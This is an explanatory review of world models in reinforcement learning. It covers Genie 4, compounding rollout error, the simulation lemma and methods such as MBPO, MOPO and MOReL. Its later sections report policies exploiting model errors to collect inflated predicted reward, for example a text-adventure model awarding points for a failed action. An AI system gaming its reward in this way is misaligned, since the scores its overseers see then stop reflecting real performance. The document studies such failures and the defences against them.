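Google announced its current model, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It turns a text description or an image into a world that a person can explore in real time with a keyboard and mouse. The person can also type instructions while exploring, for example to change the weather or add a character. Compared with earlier versions, people in the generated worlds move more naturally, and the model produces sound, including speech. Deutscher (2026), in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*,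 reports that a Gemini model monitors the generated frames, breaks complicated events into steps and checks that each step has happened. Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and offered developers worlds in 720p a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

According to Google DeepMind's overview, *Genie 4*, the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction. At the launch, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that scenes could stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. The one-minute figure is safer to rely on because it is the limit the developer gives.

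Even within that time, details can change and objects may disappear. Google DeepMind warns that this becomes more noticeable as a session goes on, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. It also lists interactions between several independent characters as an unsolved problem. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected examples that viewers had noticed in the launch videos. A castle tower changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist described as bareheaded in the prompt gained a helmet. These are casual observations of selected clips, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

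A one-minute limit alone would not prevent agents from training in Genie 4, since Dreamer agents learn long tasks from much shorter rollouts. The control inputs are a bigger obstacle for robots. In Google DeepMind's robotics demonstration, a second model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. A robot policy outputs motor commands, and to learn from them it needs a model that predicts the effect of each one. The demonstration doesn't test whether Genie 4 can predict the effects of motor commands.

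Google DeepMind describes training agents such as SIMA as one of Genie 4's future applications, and calls its robotics work early exploration. The company's examples are recordings of people steering generated worlds and a robot demonstration. It reports no policy trained in Genie 4 and no success rate in a real environment.

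## How prediction errors grow along a rollout

In training, a world model predicts each step from a recorded past, but in an imagined rollout it continues from its own output, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next. If the model puts a fireball slightly too far left, the next prediction starts from the wrong position, and the fireball may eventually miss a player it should have hit. Researchers call this compounding error.

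Suppose that at each step the model has a 1% chance of departing from what the real game would do, and that a rollout never recovers once this happens. The probability that a rollout still matches the game after *n* steps is then 0.99^n.

| Steps | 1% chance per step | 0.1% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 85% | 98% |
| 64 | 53% | 94% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 60% |

These two models would score almost the same on a test of single predictions, but only one of them is useful for rollouts of 512 steps.

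### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how model errors affect the return is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for one policy that runs in both the real environment and the model. The two share the same states, actions and discount factor γ. The lemma makes three further assumptions:

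- Every reward is between 0 and 1.
- In every state, the model's expected reward is wrong by at most ε_R.
- In every state, the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. Formally, δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities.

Let *V(s)* be the policy's expected return from state *s* in the real environment, and *V̂(s)* its expected return in the model. Then for every state,

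|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

The proof starts from the recursive form of the return. With *R* for the expected reward and *PV* for the average value of the next state, *V* = *R* + γ*PV*, and likewise *V̂* = *R̂* + γ*P̂V̂* in the model. Subtracting one from the other gives

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

The first term is at most ε_R. In the second, the model moves at most δ of the probability from some states to others. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the average by at most δ/(1 − γ). The third term is at most γ*D*, where *D* is the largest gap between *V* and *V̂* in any state. Together,

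D ≤ ε_R + γδ/(1 − γ) + γD

and solving for *D* gives the lemma.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return. A wrong transition can eliminate the whole remaining return, which is up to 1/(1 − γ), and can occur at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the horizon is squared in the transition term. A wrong reward affects only its own step, so its term contains the horizon once. Doubling the horizon doubles the possible damage from reward errors and roughly quadruples the possible damage from transition errors.

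With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the transition term is 99, when the largest possible return is 100. The guarantee is almost empty. Lobel and Parr trace part of the problem to the proof, which lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions overlap. After *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)^t, the same formula as in the table above, and this leads to a smaller bound:

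|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With perfect rewards and the same γ and δ, the bound is about 50 instead of 99. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound exactly, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. In their case, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the model moves with probability δ at each step to a state that gives no reward forever. A fireball model that wrongly added a 1% risk of death to every step would come close to this. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training models differently rather than from analysing the gap more closely.

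The lemma also limits how much return an agent can lose by training in the model. The policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the first policy's return and underestimate the second's, each by up to the bound.

### Where the lemma is too pessimistic, and where it misleads

Most errors do much less damage than the lemma allows. A model that predicts the wrong movement of leaves behind the player has a large δ but may still predict every reward correctly. Errors can also cancel, as when the model moves a car slightly too far at one step and not far enough at the next. A policy that steers back to the middle of the road shrinks earlier errors in the car's position.

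The lemma can also give false confidence because it requires the model's error to be small in every state. Training makes the error small only on average over the recordings, and a new policy may reach states they don't cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that measures the model's error only on the data-collecting policy and adds a term for how far the new policy differs from that one.

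Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive a bound of this kind:

real return ≥ predicted return − 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

Here *r_max* is the largest reward, ε_m is the model's error on the old policy's states, and ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Suppose the model is perfect on the old data, so ε_m = 0, and the new policy differs by 1%, so ε_π = 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the amount subtracted is 400, four times the largest possible return. The bound covers the case where the model is completely wrong wherever the new policy acts differently. Real models usually generalise better than that, but training a policy to maximise predicted return may lead it to the places where they don't.

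### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues' algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), avoids long rollouts by branching short ones off real experience. It learns to control simulated bodies from lists of numbers rather than images. After each real step, the algorithm

1. draws 400 states at random from everything the agent has experienced so far,
2. runs the current policy in the model for *k* steps from each of them, and
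3. updates the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined steps, using a model-free algorithm called soft actor-critic.

As with the Dreamer agents, starting from recorded states lets rollouts be much shorter than the task. However, the old policy determined where the rollouts start, so very short rollouts train the new policy mainly on states that its predecessor visited. Janner and colleagues bound the resulting gap between real and predicted return. After combining two of their terms, it is

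2 r_max/(1 − γ) · [ γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m′ ]

where ε_m′ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. The first term shrinks as rollouts get longer and the second grows. Adding one more step improves the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′, so the best length depends on the ratio of the two errors. For γ = 0.99 it works out as follows:

| Model error ε_m′ relative to policy change ε_π | Best rollout length *k* |
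|---|---|
| Equal or larger | 0 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 50% | 69 |
| 10% | 230 |

These lengths come from a worst-case bound, so they show the direction of the effect and are not recommended settings. If ε_m′ is unknown and the bound must cover the worst case on new states, the best length is always 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the model's error rises as the policy changes. It rose more slowly when the model had more training data, which justifies longer rollouts later in training.

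For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues used one-step rollouts for the first 20,000 real steps, then lengthened them gradually to 15 steps by step 100,000. Keeping rollouts at one step throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still reasonably accurate but trained a worse policy, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. When they replayed one 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread increasingly far apart and the regular hopping motion faded.

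On a four-legged body called Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic alone did after 3 million. Giving soft actor-critic as many updates per real step as MBPO, but no imagined data, helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from the model.

### Model error against critic error

A short rollout leaves most of the return to the critic, which can be wrong too. For a rollout of *H* steps, the critic learns from a target of the form

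r̂_1 + γ r̂_2 + … + γ^{H−1} r̂_H + γ^H Q

where the *r̂* are predicted rewards and *Q* is the critic's estimate of everything after the last step. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and *Q* is too high by 10. This adds 8.5 to the target after a 16-step rollout, but only 0.06 after a 512-step one. Longer rollouts therefore replace critic error with model error.

The critic's error is especially dangerous in offline training, where no new experience can expose an overestimate. Most offline methods therefore penalise actions that the recordings don't cover. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty and use long rollouts instead. They train 100 networks on the same recordings, use one of them for each rollout, and stop the rollout when the networks' predictions disagree too much. On most tasks with 1,000-step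 episodes, the length reached by a quarter of the rollouts was between 64 and 512 steps.

Stopping earlier made the agent much worse. The scores below are averages over 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking and running, and 100 is an expert's score.

| Rollouts stop when disagreement exceeds | Score |
|---|---|
| The highest value in the recordings | 80.1 |
| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 |
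| The 90th percentile | 22.5 |

In the failed runs, the critic's estimates were far above the returns the agent earned. The long rollouts also depended on layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal activations to a fixed size at every step. This limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the predicted state's distance from its starting point can grow at most linearly with the number of steps. Without layer normalisation, the predicted states in one test diverged after about ten steps.

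In MBPO, by contrast, 200-step rollouts did worse than short ones. This may be because MBPO keeps collecting real experience, which probably corrects its critic before overestimates can build up. It also gives every rollout the same length at a given stage of training, whereas Ni and colleagues stop each one where the model becomes unreliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO in a similar way. The best rollout length thus depends on the critic and the starting state as well as on the model's average accuracy.

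Long rollouts are not always better, even offline. The best competing method scored 83.6 on the same recordings. On maze tasks, where the model had to predict a four-legged robot's contacts from narrow data, Ni and colleagues' agent scored 28.8, while the best model-based competitor scored 64.9. As is common in this field, they also chose two settings for each set of recordings by testing policies in the real environment, so their scores somewhat overstate how well a truly offline agent would perform.

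### Errors from imperfect frames

Suppose a player in a generated game leaves a room containing two monsters and returns 15 seconds later to find three. The model's images may have degraded until a shadow turned into a monster, or the model may no longer have access to the frames that showed the room. A third monster may also have walked in, as could happen in the real game. These causes have different remedies, even though the result looks the same.

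The model is trained on clean recordings, but during a rollout it predicts from its own flawed frames. This mismatch, known as exposure bias, degrades the pictures. According to *HiAR* (2026), generated videos become over-saturated, repeat the same motion and gradually change their content. One way to check for exposure bias is to give the model recorded frames as context again. If the errors disappear, the model's own frames caused them.

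Adding noise to the context during training is a simple remedy, and *BAgger* (2025) notes that it makes models less sensitive to flaws in earlier frames. Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to its context when generating. Self Forcing instead trains the model on context it generated itself, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses this method for a driving simulator. *HiAR* argues that Self Forcing still treats the generated frames as clean, so the model passes on their errors with full confidence. *Clean Forcing* (2026) keeps the original video model frozen and learns how a drifted history changes the model's denoising direction, so that the change can be corrected.

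An experiment in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a policy most clearly. They trained three versions of a latent world model for a simulated robot arm. The first learned only from recorded context. The other two also learned from context in which their own predictions gradually replaced the recorded codes as training went on. The second version received a loss only on its newest prediction, and the third on every prediction in its context window. They then ran each model for 100 robot steps, or 20 predictions of five steps each, and trained a policy in it.

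| Training of the world model | Image accuracy after 100 steps (PSNR) | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded context only | 15.5 dB | 61.4% |
| Own predictions, loss on the newest one | 23.8 dB | 68.0% |
| Own predictions, loss on all of them | 25.2 dB | 71.2% |

The gain of almost 10 dB means that squared pixel error fell to roughly one-ninth of its previous value. The policy's success rate improved much less, by about 10 percentage points. The policy's rollouts lasted at most 50 steps, so they ended before the drift was at its worst. The difference between the two lowest success rates is small enough that it could be due to chance.

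A rollout can also differ in length from the training sequences. If every training sequence fits inside the context window, a transformer always has the start of a recording in context and may come to depend on it. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained Dreamer 4 on sequences of 256 frames with a window of 192, which helps the model continue past the lengths it was trained on. The WoVR robot system instead keeps the first real frame in the context as an anchor.

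### Forgetting what has left the context window

Even if a model predicted every frame perfectly, it could still forget earlier parts of the scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* keeps a fixed number of recent frames and discards the oldest as it adds new ones. This lets it generate video of any length without increasing the computation per frame, but once it discards the last frame showing a building, it can only generate a plausible replacement. *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025) attributes the forgetting of earlier scenes to the limited number of stored frames and adds a separate store of the scene's 3D geometry.

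Attention computation grows with the square of the window's length, so widening the window from 10 to 30 seconds takes about nine times the attention computation and three times the memory for activations. The model may also learn little from the longer window. In the training videos for *Memorizon* (2026), only 3.8% of 30-second windows contained a return to an earlier place, so remembering earlier places would rarely have helped the model's predictions.

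*Memorizon* instead retrieves relevant earlier frames for each short chunk of video. This made revisited places more consistent on every test set, even for a model trained on 10-second clips. Training on spans of up to 200 seconds improved consistency further. A wider window without retrieval did not work as well. Retrieving one set of frames for a whole clip lost most of the benefit, because different parts of the clip show different views.

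Retrieval can restore how a room looked but not what has happened in it since. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine video models on 260 cases in which the camera leaves a place and returns. Models that preserved static scenes well did not necessarily do well at continuing events that were out of view, such as a monster crossing the room. The models' memory also got worse with each further visit.

Ordinary video scores can miss all of this. *Echo-Memory* (2026) notes that measures such as PSNR and FVD don't directly test whether a place is the same on return. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns that a model can predict the next few frames well and still fail a task that depends on an object seen earlier. For policies trained on 15-step rollouts, the more likely problem is that the starting context no longer includes something the policy needs, such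 as where the agent left its tools. Forgetting within the rollout is rarely the problem.

### Randomness that no model could predict

Some differences between a rollout and a recording come from chance rather than model error. Suppose a monster has 16 separate chances to shoot a fireball, each with a probability of 10%. A perfect model reproduces the recorded outcome of one chance with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and all 16 with probability 0.82^16, or about 4%. Its δ in the simulation lemma is still zero, so model error would not harm a policy trained in it. Comparing one rollout with one recording can't distinguish this model from a bad one. A better test is to generate many rollouts from the same start and check whether fireballs appear as often as they do in the real game.

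The remedy is to predict a distribution and sample from it, without treating a wide distribution as a sign that the model is unreliable. The disagreement measure that Ni and colleagues use distinguishes random outcomes from unreliable predictions. In a small test, their recordings covered only one of two slot machines, and that machine paid out at random half of the time. The networks agreed closely on its average payout and disagreed about ten times as much on the machine missing from the recordings. A rollout can therefore continue through a random event that the model has learned to predict and stop at one it has no data about.

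Some events seem random only because the model lacks information. Dreamer 4's predictions, for example, became more accurate once the model received the player's actions. But no extra input would let a model predict a truly random shot. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also points to sudden changes such as contact between objects, where a tiny difference in position determines whether a gripper catches a cup or knocks it over. In such cases, even a very good model can predict only how likely each outcome is over a long rollout.

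## How policies exploit model errors, and the defences

A world model's errors can make the predicted return of a rollout too high or too low. For a fixed policy, some of these errors cancel out over many rollouts. Training makes overestimates more common because it keeps changes to the policy that raise the predicted return, whether they are real improvements or exploit the model's errors.

### Why optimisation favours errors

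Suppose an agent has 100 plans to choose from, all with the same true return *V*. The model predicts

V̂_i = V + e_i

where the errors *e_i* are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictions are right on average, but the agent picks the plan with the highest one, and the model overrates that plan by about 2.5 on average. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) writes the general effect as σm_N, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard Gaussian. It comes to 1.5 for 10 plans and 3.9 for 10,000, so a more thorough search ends with a more overrated plan.

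The bias doesn't require Gaussian errors. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest prediction is at least as large as the highest average:

E[ max_i V̂_i ] ≥ max_i E[ V̂_i ]

Smith and Winkler introduced the effect as the "optimizer's curse" in 2006, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). Auction winners have the same problem, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value the most. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the winning bid averaged $10.01.

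The search still helps if some plans really are better than others. If the true returns also have a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest prediction has a predicted return about 3.5 above average and a true return about 1.8 above average. The bigger danger is that errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 90 of the 100 equally good plans stay in familiar situations, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 10 lead to situations with little data, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The agent will pick one of those 10 about 99% of the time.

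Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, found that the policies they trained for simulated robots tended to exploit regions where the model had little data, and that training often failed catastrophically. Checking the model on held-out recordings doesn't prevent this, because those recordings cover the same situations as the training data, while training steers the policy towards situations they don't cover.

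Real policy training adjusts one policy gradually, and the model makes many of the same errors on similar policies. The calculations above therefore show the direction of the bias better than its size.

Compounding error is a separate problem. It occurs even under a fixed policy, grows with rollout length, and can lower the predicted return as well as raise it. Exploitation can start from a single wrong step. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a text adventure in which a world model wrote the game's replies. When the policy tried to dance in a closet, the model replied that dancing wasn't possible there but also awarded ten points, an error that shorter rollouts would not have prevented. The policy treated this as a success in its next decision.

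### Can a model be good enough to be safe?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in terms of how a model ranks policies. With *J* for the return in the real environment and *Ĵ* for the return in the model, the model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The main theorem covers policies whose action probabilities can vary smoothly, in environments with a finite number of states and actions. Except in the trivial case where every policy earns the same return, a model either ranks all of these policies exactly as the real environment does or reverses the order of at least one pair. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the real return and lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be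 identical. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the theorem applies to them too.

This is less alarming than it sounds. The reversal may be tiny, and training may never come across it. The more useful result is a safe horizon, which allows reversals as long as they are small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a model that misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε on both sides as long as

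1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.99, would require a δ of about 0.0001. Like the simulation lemma it builds on, this worst-case guarantee requires the error to be small in every state.

### Sampling from several models

In the fireball game, Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by raising the temperature, which adds noise everywhere. An ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data, adds variation mainly where the networks disagree. Kurutach and colleagues gave each network different initial weights and showed it the data in a different order. At every imagined step, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state, so a policy can't rely on an error that only one of them makes. After every five policy updates, the program tests the policy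 in each network. It normally stops training and collects new real data once the policy improves in fewer than 70% of them.

On standard simulated control tasks, this approach matched leading model-free algorithms with about a hundredth of the real experience. The ensemble was not the only reason, because Kurutach and colleagues also stopped passing gradients back through the model, which made training much more stable.

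An ensemble helps less when its networks share errors. Suppose the agent ranks the same 100 equally good plans by the average prediction of five networks. If the networks' errors are independent, the agent overrates the chosen plan by 1.1 instead of 2.5. If half of the error variance is common to all five, it overrates the plan by 1.9, and adding more networks could not bring this below about 1.8. Networks with the same design and the same recordings are likely to share some errors, especially about events that the recordings don't include.

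### MOPO: subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Two methods from 2020 discourage the policy from entering uncertain regions at all. Both were designed for offline training, where no new experience can correct the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here *u* estimates the model's error for action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning starts from an exact expression for how much the model overrates a policy:

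Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[ Σ_t γ^t G(s_t, a_t) ]

*G* is the difference in true value between the model's predicted next state and the real one, and the average is over imagined rollouts. If rewards are at most *r_max*, no state has a value above *r_max*/(1 − γ). When *u* is a true upper bound on the model's error, *G* is therefore at most *u r_max*/(1 − γ). Subtracting γ times this amount at every step gives a penalised return that can't exceed the policy's real return, though a policy trained on it can still choose badly.

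In practice no one knows a true upper bound on the model's error. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an ensemble, and they acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. They also choose the penalty weight λ by hand. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theoretical λ would be 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 would cancel almost all of a step's reward.

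MOPO beat MBPO, a similar algorithm without the penalty, on 11 of 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking and running. When both were trained on everything an improving agent had experienced with the one-legged Hopper, MOPO scored 67.5 and MBPO 49.8, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Results varied widely between runs, however.

The predicted standard deviation also includes real randomness. Even if a model has learned exactly how often a monster fires, it will predict a wide range of outcomes, and MOPO will penalise the policy for going near the monster. A measure based on disagreement between models avoids this. MOPO's penalty is still used, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which combines it with a standard policy-gradient algorithm to train real robots.

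### MOReL: ending the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the rollout moves permanently to an extra state called HALT, which gives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, HALT has a value of −100, so the policy learns to avoid actions likely to lead there. In the practical version, a pair counts as unknown when the predictions of an ensemble differ by more than a threshold (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

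MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm. Like MOPO, it guarantees that a policy's return in the modified model is approximately a lower bound on its real return. Kidambi and colleagues note that the test for unknown actions may also flag actions whose outcomes the model predicts accurately, because the test depends on whether the algorithm can guarantee that accuracy.

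A hard cutoff can block a good route because of one uncertain step. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then go back to familiar states. The cutoff threshold is also hard to set. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict threshold throws away useful imagined experience, while a loose one lets in states the model can't predict. The long-rollout method of Ni and colleagues also stops when its networks disagree, but it adds no penalty and uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return.

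### Staying close to a trusted policy and refreshing the model

Another defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does. This needs no estimate of the model's error, but it restricts the policy even where the model is accurate, which Kidambi and colleagues consider overly conservative. When the real environment is available, the designer can instead run the new policy there, collect data and retrain the model on it.

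*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) tested both defences in a game where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The world model predicted the state of 206 characters and buildings from lists of numbers. The policy trained only in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. Real games supplied data for the model and were used to identify the best version of the policy.

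Refreshing the model was not enough by itself. In two runs with a continuously retrained model, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and the two runs needed nine resets in total. Imagined reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23 during the collapse, and none of the other quantities Kieto measured inside the model did much better. Real kills and deaths correlated with wins at 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the model gave too much reward for safely gaining experience and the designer's reward penalised dying.

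Kieto stopped the collapse by removing the death penalty and adding a penalty for moving away from an "anchor", the version of the policy that had done best in real games. In a separate comparison, the anchor prevented the collapse, while removing the death penalty only delayed it by about ten updates. A new version replaces the anchor if it wins at least nine more games than the anchor out of 300 fresh real games, so the policy can keep improving. The final policy won 70.2% of its games from one side of the map and none from the other. The built-in opponent also won none from that other side when it played against itself.

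Refreshing the model made it more accurate in the final policy's games. The original model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on its own training recordings, but 1.79 times the real number in those games. The refreshed model predicted 1.16 times the real number. Kieto then froze both models and trained the same starting policy in each for 40 updates. In 600 real games, the policy trained in the original model won 49.0% and the one trained in the refreshed model won 58.2%, compared with 53% for the starting policy. Training in the original model therefore probably did not improve the policy.

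These defences relied heavily on real play. The loop used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. Collecting that much experience with a robot would be impractical. Each main run was also done only once.

### Two recent filters for imagined experience

Liu, Peng and colleagues presented uncertainty-guided imagination at the AAAI conference in 2026, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*. They add five small networks to DreamerV3 and, as in Plan2Explore, give the agent a bonus where the networks' predictions disagree. The agent also discards rollouts that go too far beyond what the model knows:

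1. For each step *t* of the rollout, keep a running mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the disagreement.
2. Flag a state if its disagreement is above μ_t + 2σ_t.
3. Discard the whole rollout if at least 25% of its states have a flag.

Each step needs its own statistics because disagreement normally rises along a rollout, so a single threshold would flag mostly late states. The 25% rule lets a rollout pass through a few unfamiliar states, which the agent can then investigate in the real environment.

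In a simulated motorway driving task, the agent travelled 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. The bonus and the filter each improved on DreamerV3, and using both worked best. On six control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. However, Liu and colleagues chose these tasks and their five Atari games because DreamerV3 did poorly on them, so the typical gain may be smaller. The driving agent's crash intensity was also worse, at 3,064 against DreamerV3's 2,449, perhaps partly because it drove further.

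The filter compares each rollout with other recent ones. If the policy gradually moves all its rollouts into a region the model wasn't trained on, the running mean rises too, and the filter may discard few of them.

In *HaWMPO* (September 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues improve VLA policies for robots using a frozen video model and a separate network trained to recognise the model's false predictions. They first give the video model actions from recordings of successful and failed attempts, then compare each eight-frame clip it generates with the real video. The comparison uses four measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: similarity of image features, depth, motion and picture quality. The target score is 1 minus their average, so a higher score means a less reliable clip. The network learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image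 of the rollout. It can therefore score imagined clips for which no real video exists.

During policy training, the score *H* reduces the reward *R*:

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

With α = 0.3, a clip with a score of 0.5 keeps 85% of its reward, and even the worst possible clip keeps 70%. The rule can only reduce rewards, so it can't help when the model wrongly predicts a failure.

Chen and colleagues checked the network on 50 clips that people had labelled. It gave a higher score to a false clip than to a sound one in 94% of possible pairs. Picture quality alone managed only 31%, worse than chance, so a sharp image says little about whether a prediction is true. They then trained policies for three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms:

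| Success rate by task group | Imitation only | WMPO | WoVR, with a frozen world model | HaWMPO, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 54.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The WoVR column is effectively the same system without the reliability score. The score helped on Spatial and slightly on Object, but hurt slightly on Goal. Raising α to 1 brought Goal up to 66.2%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the more severe false predictions in those tasks. The best setting varied by task, and they found it by measuring success in the simulator. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and WoVR in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

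### When the model is confidently wrong

The main objection to all these uncertainty measures is that they may fail where they are needed most. If no recording shows a certain kind of failure, every network in an ensemble may predict success, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the prediction is reliable. *GroundedDream* (2026) describes a related problem. Two robot world models trained mainly on successful demonstrations systematically overestimated how often policies would succeed, especially weaker policies. An ensemble trained on the same demonstrations could well do the same.

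A policy trained with MOPO maximises *r̂* − λ*u*, so it benefits from errors in the uncertainty estimate *u* as well as in the predicted reward *r̂*. Among actions with inflated rewards, training will favour those whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates. A learned score like HaWMPO's has the same weakness, because it is trained on clips of recorded actions and the policy may find actions those clips don't cover.

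An imperfect estimate of model error can still be useful. MOPO's estimate had no guarantee, yet it improved nearly every score. Such estimates are worth using but not sufficient on their own, because average scores can improve even when a few serious errors go undetected.

A second reply is to bring in evidence from outside the model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people which of two imagined rollouts is more realistic, and training the model to make the preferred one more likely:

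P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)})

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two rollouts. The person comparing them has to be asked which is more realistic. If asked which is better at reaching the exit, they might choose one where a model error lets the agent walk through a wall.

In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing starting points evenly instead of concentrating on uncertain ones gave 93.2% with the same number of comparisons. But a program that knew the true rules supplied the labels, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy without training policies in it. Their method uses ensemble disagreement to select comparisons, so it may rarely select cases where the models agree on a wrong prediction.

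Testing a policy in the real environment is the most direct check. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends combining suitable rollout lengths, caution about uncertain predictions, new real data and independent physical evaluation. Kieto's results support the last two, because real games revealed a collapse that did not show up in the imagined scores. He did not test ensemble disagreement, which might have given some warning.

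### The cost of caution

A penalty for uncertainty applies to good new behaviour as well as bad. Suppose the recorded behaviour earns 50 and the model predicts it almost perfectly. A new route would earn 60, as the model predicts, but its uncertainty adds up to 4 over the rollout. With a penalty weight of λ = 5, the new route's penalised return is 40, and the policy stays with the old one. With λ = 2, it is 52, and the policy switches. But with λ = 2 the policy would also switch to a bad route that the model wrongly predicts will earn 60, if its uncertainty were the same. If the policy stays with the old route, offline training can't reveal that the new one was better, because it never tries the new route in the real environment.

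Some of MOPO's results fit this pattern. On recordings from a partly trained Hopper, it scored 28.0, no better than the 29.0 from imitating the recordings. When half of the recordings came from an expert, MOPO scored 23.7, while imitation scored 111.9. The unpenalised algorithm scored 56.0 on the same mixed recordings, so the penalty may have lowered the score, but model error must also have played a part. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings contain it.

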